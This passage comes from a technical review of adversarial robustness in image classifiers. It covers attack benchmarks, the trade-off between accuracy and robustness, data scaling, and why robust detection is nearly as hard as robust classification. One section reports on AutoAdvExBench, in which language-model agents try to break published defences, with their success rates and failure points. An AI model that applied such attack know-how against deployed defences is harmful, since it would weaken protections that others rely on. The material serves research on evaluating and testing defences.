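| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

In the ℓ∞ norm, which most published rankings use, the new attacks did no better than AutoAttack on average. Their largest gain was in ℓ2, where they reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. But that network, like most of the others, was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. On the four CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best that known gradient attacks can do when a network is tested under the norm used in its training, and less reliable under other norms.

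Scionis and colleagues also object to ranking networks at a single budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two. Only one pair of ImageNet networks swapped places above the standard ℓ∞ budget, so much of the movement probably happens at small budgets, where clean accuracy matters most.

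The ensembles can't replace the checks for gradient masking. All seven methods follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles don't accurately measure the robustness of defences that hide or break gradients.

### Language-model agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could devise these attacks. An early version of the benchmark, described by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 textbook-style ones, which Google had rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within a budget, usually 8/255. It breaks the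 defence if the defence's accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

| Version | Attacker | Textbook-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| July 2025 | best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The March version also records where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked as an attack on 13, and PGD worked on 11. The largest drop, from 51 to 31, came before any attack began and had more to do with messy research code than with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Agents that reached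 the final stage and encountered masked gradients never worked out how to fix them.

An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than an expert's failure. Its successes also need careful interpretation, because Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings. But an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence in March 2025, so designers can afford to try one before publishing.

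Agents would probably score much higher now than they did in July 2025. Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both models are old. No scores for newer models appear to be public.

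## The limits of adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better than other defences, but networks trained this way are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Their robustness is also mostly limited to the kind of perturbation used in training, and it rises slowly with more data and computation. Some attacked images no longer fit their labels, so 100% robust accuracy is a doubtful target.

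### Lost clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel made this comparison for the 186 robust models in RobustBench. The table gives the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Loss against the same or a similar architecture | Loss against the same architecture only | Loss against the best ordinary model |
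|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |

Bunzel found an exact architectural match for only 90 of the models. Nearly all the others were compared with a related network, such as one with 40 layers in place of one with 70. The matched figures may also understate the loss of accuracy on clean images, because many of the ordinary networks used older training methods and no synthetic images. But the averages also include many early robust models, which may overstate the loss. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so they make about 13 times as many mistakes.

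Whether the loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. An undefended network with 99.5% clean accuracy classifies practically no attacked images correctly. If fewer than about 7% of inputs are attacks, the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall. A defender may still prefer the robust one, because an attacker can choose the mistakes that do the most harm.

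### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

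Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each one alone barely predicts the label, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

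No classifier can avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy here. The strong feature is misleading in about 50 of every 1,000 inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most ten mistakes on the 1,000, so it must get at least 40 of those 50 right by following the weak features instead of the strong one. An attacker can then shift the weak features of the other 950 inputs towards the wrong class, which gives them the same distribution as clean inputs of the wrong class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier therefore follows the weak features on at least 80% of these inputs and gets them wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

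In this example, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is a property of the distribution.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. They measured the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any one colour value, between images of different classes. The closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set were 0.212 apart, or 54 colour levels. An attacker who can change each colour value by at most eight levels cannot turn either image into the other, or even make them identical by changing both.

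They also proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays correct.

The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that it applies to real images. The theorem concerns every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset, as the researchers acknowledge. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two samples are far apart, even if their distributions overlap. In 50,000 samples from the Tsipras example above, every pair from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. At a perturbation budget of 0.06, the dataset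 would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier could be both very accurate and robust.

Their training experiments are better evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. If the network trained without dropout had already reached an unavoidable trade-off, both accuracies could not have risen together.

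Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found that CIFAR-10 contains useful but fragile features of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described. They removed the 512 leading principal components from every image, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what was left still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the variance, which is too little for robust classification, but a network trained on them alone still reached 39% accuracy.

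Theoretical results from 2026 point in both directions, depending on their assumptions:

- **A loss that remains.** *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for its simplified models, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy below the optimum by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. The only exception is a one-dimensional case.
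- **Low error on both kinds of image.** Zhang and colleagues analysed a simplified vision transformer on data in which one image patch carries a clear class signal. Their bound on the clean error is exp(−K), where K grows with the strength of the signal, and their bound on the robust error is exp(−K(1 − τ/s)²), where τ is the budget per patch and s is the length of the signal. If the budget is half the signal's length, a clean bound of one in 100 million becomes a robust bound of one in 100.
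- **A small shift in the boundary.** Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier's shape. They proved that the decision boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the ideal clean boundary if that boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners.

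The result of Morris and colleagues contrasts with earlier proofs that accuracy and robustness conflict severely for linear classifiers, and it supports Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion that robustness conflicts more with simplicity than with accuracy. But a small shift can still change many labels if many images lie close to the boundary. The finite-data version of the result also needs a training set whose size grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d) for inputs with d entries. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that is a number with almost 7,000 digits.

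Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict for some distributions but not others, and nobody has established how much of the accuracy lost on real photographs is unavoidable. Much of the early loss was avoidable, since the average clean accuracy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% for those published in 2024.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. In their main model, the two classes are bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, with the same noise in every direction. The classifier's weights w are the average of the training examples, with the sign reversed for those from the negative class.

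For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 5. A single training example gives a poor estimate of θ, but the errors in the estimate's 10,000 entries mostly cancel when the classifier sums over the features to get a score. The margin on new inputs averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right.

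An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can make the errors in w add up instead, which lowers the margin by 0.5‖w‖₁. When w is learned from a single training example, most of ‖w‖₁ comes from noise in that example. The attack lowers the margin by about 20,300, so the classifier is almost always wrong. With 25 training examples, the noise in w is five times smaller, so the same attack lowers the margin by only about 5,800 and the classifier is almost always right.

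In general, one example can be enough for high clean accuracy in this model, while high robust accuracy requires about ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. Photographs don't form bell-shaped clouds, so the theorem doesn't determine how many a network needs, but it shows that a dataset can be large enough for clean accuracy and too small for robustness. CIFAR-10 seemed to be such a dataset. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, an adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images.

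The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of input. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, so rounding each one to the nearer value completely removes a small perturbation. A classifier that does this needs no more data than an ordinary one. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why researchers achieved robustness much earlier on MNIST than on colour photographs.

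Prach and Lampert constructed a much worse case, in which each input has several large features, all +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. One tiny extra feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule one combination at a time. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On average over all possible rules, no learning method can then exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

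Prach and Lampert trained networks on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that each doubling of the data added about five points of certified (proven) robust accuracy. More computation on the same data helped much less, and its gains levelled off. Their networks were built so that the output can't change faster than the input, and they used a small ℓ2 budget of 36/255. The five-point gain may therefore not carry over to adversarial training at 8/255, but the large gains from synthetic images suggest that adversarial training is also limited by a shortage of data.

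However, some extra training data can reduce robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful signal in hard examples is smaller than the attacker's budget. In this model, adding more hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy.

### Scaling laws and the cost of reaching human level

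To predict how far more data and larger networks could raise robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. One of their formulas for the resulting loss is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters stand for constants that they fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images lower both B and E.

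With good synthetic images, the most efficient way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, each should be about ten times as large. Earlier record networks were too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same computation, compared with the earlier network's 70.69%. With more computation, the same approach produced the 73.71% network.

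The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90%, which is also the estimate for people, even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The network that reached 73.71% used a little over 10²¹, so the remaining 16 or 17 points would require nearly a billion times as much computation, with an average gain of less than two points for each tenfold increase.

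The exact figure deserves little confidence because it is extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three different formulas and got similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three assume the same type of network and training method. A better method could shift the curve, as they point out.

Later work has barely raised robust accuracy. The most credible newer result on CIFAR-10, a vision transformer by Wu and colleagues, is only 1.3 points better. Bunzel notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. Nobody appears to have published comparable scaling laws for transformers on this task, so it's unclear whether their robust accuracy would level off at the same point.

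Work in other areas gives some reason to expect better scaling, but none of it tests the CIFAR-10 forecast:

- **Text classifiers.** In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the computation needed to bring an attack's success rate below 10% grew with model size to the power 0.6, more slowly than the computation for pretraining. As a share of pretraining, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. However, a fixed 10% target on a task such as spam detection may be much easier than human-level robustness on images.
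- **Non-gradient attacks on images.** *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. These attacks used random noise, masks and ordinary image corruptions, which are much weaker than a perturbation calculated from gradients.
- **Computation at the time of use.** *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness when models that accept both text and images do more computation on each input, provided their training has prepared them to use it.

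### When the label no longer fits

A robust accuracy of 100% is a sensible goal only if every attacked image still matches its label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this for the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people also classified the clean versions.

The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that people fail on about 10% of attacked images comes from this figure. At least 3 of these 10 percentage points are not due to the attack, since the same people misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions. The network had misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 images without any attack.

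A separate count better estimates how many attacked images no longer fit their labels. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. The rest showed nothing recognisable.

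To reach 100%, a network would have to call such an image a horse even if people clearly saw something else. A higher score would mean that the network agreed less with people. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the 727 invalid images from the test, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images explain why the target should be below 100% but not why networks do worse than people.

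The study is too small to set a new target. All three participants knew the project, and nobody tested whether people would get the other 7,371 images right. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed to fool them. That figure may be close to the scaling laws' plateau partly by coincidence, because it depends on which images fooled a particular network, while the plateau is extrapolated from the losses of many networks.

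Invalid images could also account for some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. A change of eight levels is sometimes enough to make a thumbnail of one class look like another, even though images in the dataset may be 54 levels apart. Under this budget, the correct answer for such a thumbnail is still its original label, which people would reject. Adversarial training uses the original label too, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid images. The network then learns the label "horse" for pictures that don't look like horses.

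They argue that attacks should be limited to valid images. This is hard to automate, because a program that could reliably tell whether an attacked picture still shows a horse would already be a robust classifier. A smaller perturbation budget would be simpler, but it would also exclude many perturbations that leave the picture recognisable.

### Attacks outside the training budget

An attacker doesn't have to keep to the norm or budget used in training. A defender can train with a larger budget, but this lowers clean accuracy further. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) did this on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks, using the same budget for training and testing. As the budget rose from 4/255 to 12/255 and then 16/255, the most robust network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 62.1% to 32.1% and then 25.9%. Its clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 71.1% and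 then 58.4%. Networks trained with two other methods fell to 0% under AutoAttack at 12/255. Stronger attacks during training would probably give better results, but at 16/255 more of the attacked images would also be invalid.

Changing the norm is often more effective for the attacker. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several norms. Their average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were consistently weakest under the ℓ1 norm, which allows a large change to any single colour value.

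A linear classifier shows why protection against one norm can weaken protection against another. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift its score by ε‖w‖₁, so training against this attack favours a few large weights over many small ones. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the score by ε times the largest weight, by changing only the pixel with that weight. The table compares two classifiers whose weights have the same Euclidean length, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

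| Weights | Shift under ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Shift under ℓ1, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 equal weights of 0.018 | 1.74 | 0.22 |
| 100 equal weights of 0.1, the rest zero | 0.31 | 1.20 |

Concentrating the weights makes the ℓ∞ attack less than a fifth as effective and the ℓ1 attack more than five times as effective. A defender who has to withstand both attacks needs a compromise.

Multi-norm training aims for this compromise by training a network on several kinds of perturbation. In the version used in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), the training program picks a norm for each batch of images, attacks the images within that norm's budget and updates the weights as usual. Researchers measure the result by union accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under all the norms tested. *S2O* (2026) uses budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12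 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, and also tests smaller ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the hardest of the three norms, and it is often lower because different images fail under different norms.

The results are still modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses among them for each image. It reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier multi-norm methods. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reached 39.7%, compared with 37.5% and 35.8%. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images was 73.6%, so attacks under at least one norm caused it to misclassify almost half of the images it could otherwise classify correctly. Scale may also help, judging by the ℓ2 and ℓ1 results of Wang and colleagues' large ImageNet network, but that network too was weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

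Many changes to an image don't fit any of these budgets. Shifting an image by one pixel, for example, can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, a change 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Rotations and changes of colour or brightness can also exceed the budgets. Researchers call many of these changes "semantic attacks" because they alter properties of the picture that a person could name.

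*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training against one kind of attack affects robustness to others. It used 21 attacks and started from a CIFAR-10 network already trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Further training against norm-limited perturbations improved robustness to most semantic attacks, so adversarial training gives some protection beyond the perturbation limit used in training. But training on most of the semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. Across all pairs of attacks, the losses outweighed the gains, so training against more attacks doesn't necessarily make a network more robust overall.

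## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that one can turn any detector that withstands every attack of size ε into a classifier that withstands every attack of size ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow to run. Claiming that a detector is robust at 8/255 is therefore about as strong as claiming that a classifier is robust at 4/255, and researchers have a much better idea of what is plausible for classifiers.

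### From a detector to a classifier

In the theorem, a classifier and its detector form one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images on which it is robust. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

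Tramèr's classifier handles a possibly perturbed input x̂ as follows.

1. It runs the system on x̂. If the system gives a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and outputs the label of that input, x′.
3. If there is no such input, it picks a label at random.

Suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

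d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance. So x′ is also within ε of x, and its label is correct too. The classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Its clean accuracy is no lower than the system's either.

For example, suppose a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 10 on a line. The system answers "cat" below 2 and "dog" above 8 and rejects everything in between, so it withstands any shift of up to 8. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects the input, and the classifier searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8. It finds accepted points only below 2, so it answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, the search also reaches points above 8, where the system answers "dog", so the classifier may be wrong.

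Engineers use the same argument for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest codeword. If the sender transmitted 000, the receiver correctly decodes 001 as 000 but wrongly decodes 011 as 111. In Tramèr's version, clean images are the codewords and the perturbation is the transmission error.

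The search makes the classifier impractical, because when the detector is a neural network, no known method is guaranteed to find an accepted input near a given image efficiently. A gradient search might often find one, and it would also test the detector. If it started from an image perturbed by at most ε/2 and found an accepted input with the wrong label within another ε/2, that input would be within ε of the original image and so would be a successful attack.

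The construction uses the trained detector and needs no more training data. Limits on robust classification that come from the data therefore also apply to detectors, at twice the budget. In the example based on the work of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06. A detector with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy with detection at 0.12. (Tramèr's paper halves the budget here, but the theorem implies doubling it.) Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness can require more data extends to detectors by the same reasoning.

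### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector takes the classifier's label for x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂, and otherwise it outputs the label.

Suppose the classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts x, because the classifier gives every input that close the same label. If an attacker changes x to an input x̂ at most ε away, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. If it labels x̂ incorrectly, the labels of x̂ and the midpoint differ, and the detector rejects x̂.

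Tramèr states this result for any distance metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between the original image and the altered one. A midpoint always exists under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but may not under the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels. If an attacker changes three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both versions.

The resulting detector loses clean accuracy because it rejects every clean image too close to a decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. If that figure is exact, the construction turns the network into a detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 73.71% at 16/255. But the detector's clean accuracy would also be 73.71%, compared with 93.68% for the original network.

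### Fourteen detectors and what they implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check published results. Most papers on detectors don't report robust accuracy with detection, but it is at least

1 − (clean error + false-positive rate + share of attacks missed).

This estimate is conservative because it can count the same image more than once. One CIFAR-10 detector, by Jayaram Raghuram and others, had a clean error of 5%, a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% at an ℓ2 distance of 4.0. Subtracting these from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem therefore implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%.

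David Miller and others reported in 2019 that another CIFAR-10 detector had a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. If this was correct, there was also a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier then known had 30%. Such a classifier would have been a far greater achievement than the detector, but the paper did not mention it.

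Tramèr checked 14 detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. The table lists eight of the 14.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier then known at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
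| Miller | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Lee (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. Some of the detectors' designers may never have meant to make a claim about the worst case. Later attacks broke several of these detectors, as Carlini and Wagner had broken earlier ones.

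Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector works. Roth's noise test passed, with 66% against 79%, but attackers who took it into account defeated it almost completely.

The check can also show that a perturbation budget is too large to be meaningful. Raghuram and others tested their detector on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. No detector can flag that 8 as an attack without also rejecting clean 8s.

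Certified defences come with proofs, so a weak attack can't inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The close match suggests that, with current techniques, allowing a defence to reject inputs about doubles the perturbation budget it can handle at a similar accuracy. But two pairs of figures are not much evidence, and Tramèr adds that the theorem is less informative for certified defences. With unlimited computation, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible perturbation, so a slow classifier with a better proof would not be surprising.

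### Checking a detector from 2026

*Learning to Verify* reports enough figures to run the same check. The defence adds a second network, the verifier, to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images that fool the classifier, with their original labels. In use, the classifier chooses a label, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that label too low a probability.

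The classifier's clean error is 7.0% and the false-positive rate is 5.6%. When the attack at 8/255 targeted both networks, 57.2% of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier. Robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 100 − 7.0 − 5.6 − 57.2, or about 30%. The theorem then implies that a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The detector's figures are believable because the best classifiers had already reached about 79% at 4/255 in 2021, and newer ones probably do better. The figures may still be a little high, because each attack aimed at one chosen wrong label, and an attacker could try all nine.

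The result is believable partly because it is modest. The reported figures also imply that robust accuracy with detection is below about 42%, even if the three kinds of error overlap as much as possible. Gonçalves and colleagues' adversarially trained network of the same depth reached 44.3% under AutoAttack without rejecting any inputs, although its clean accuracy was lower.

The experiments also show that the verifier's robustness comes from adversarial training. In one test, removing that training raised the share of attacks that got past the verifier from 53.8% to 99.8%. The verifier's clean accuracy is 85.7%, close to the 85.0% of Gonçalves and colleagues' network. It is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that checks another classifier's answers, as one would expect if detecting attacks is about as hard as classifying attacked images.

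The verifier doesn't protect against attacks in other norms. Against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, it flagged only 2.7% of adversarial images at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones.

### Unlimited computation at run time

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether a very slow classifier could be much more robust than a fast one. If it could, a strong detector would be less surprising. The existence of a robust classifier would not be surprising by itself, since people seem to be robust to small perturbations. But the theorem shows how to build one from a detector without extra training data.

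Tramèr argues that extra computation probably wouldn't help much, because a shortage of data seems to limit robustness, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' model. The slow classifier can also use its computation only to search around each new input with an already trained detector.

Later work makes this less certain, since some vision-language models have become more robust by doing more computation on each input. But these models do nothing like the theorem's exhaustive search, so they don't settle the question.

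There are also artificial classification problems, based on cryptography, for which robust classifiers exist but no efficient algorithm can learn one. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for such a problem, because the classifier that the detector implies could still be slow. Tramèr doubts that classifying photographs is such a problem, since people do it quickly.

### Weaker attackers, patches and batches

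Robust accuracy with detection counts every perturbation within the budget, including ones that no attacker would find. A detector can therefore work well against attackers with limited knowledge without implying that a robust classifier exists. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) reports a detector for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. The detector caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks at 3/255 and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images. The attacker had full access to CLIP but did not try to evade the detector.

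If the detector did equally well against every possible perturbation, the theorem would imply that a slow classifier could keep more than 99.9% of CLIP's correct answers under any perturbation up to 1.5/255. Wan and Yang don't claim this. Their result may hold against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

The same applies to detectors with a secret key. The key may make successful perturbations hard to find, but for any particular key the theorem still sets a minimum on how many exist.

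The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches don't meet this requirement if they are measured by the area they alter. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 × 5 square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier's search changes another in the bottom right corner. Each change covers 25 pixels, but the only square patch that covers both is the whole image, with 1,024 pixels. A detector that withstands any 5 × 5 patch may fail against the two changes combined, so the proof doesn't apply to patches measured this way.

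A weaker version of the argument still holds, with the factor of two applying to the number of patches instead of the budget. A detector that withstands any two 5 × 5 patches yields a slow classifier that withstands any one, because the attacker's patch and the patch added during the classifier's search together make two.

Batch tests, which accept or reject a whole group of images, fall outside the theorem as Tramèr states it, but a similar argument applies. Suppose a test accepts clean batches and, when no image has moved by more than ε, rejects every perturbed batch in which the classifier gets more than a tenth of the images wrong. If an attacker moves each image by at most ε/2, a slow search can find a batch that the test accepts by moving each image by up to another ε/2. By the triangle inequality, each image is then within ε of the original, so the classifier labels at least nine-tenths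 of them correctly. A batch test this good would therefore also imply a robust classifier.

This conclusion does not apply to real batch tests because they are much weaker than the detectors it assumes. USAD, the test by Zhou and colleagues, often misses batches in which only a few images are adversarial. Even a test that rejects every batch of 50 images whose labels are all wrong implies only that some classifier can label at least one of the 50 correctly.

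### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation, in which the defender may answer suspicious inputs with a second method instead of only flagging them. In its model, the defender trains a model f and shows it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. All parties have limited time and data, and the defender can keep some information from training private.

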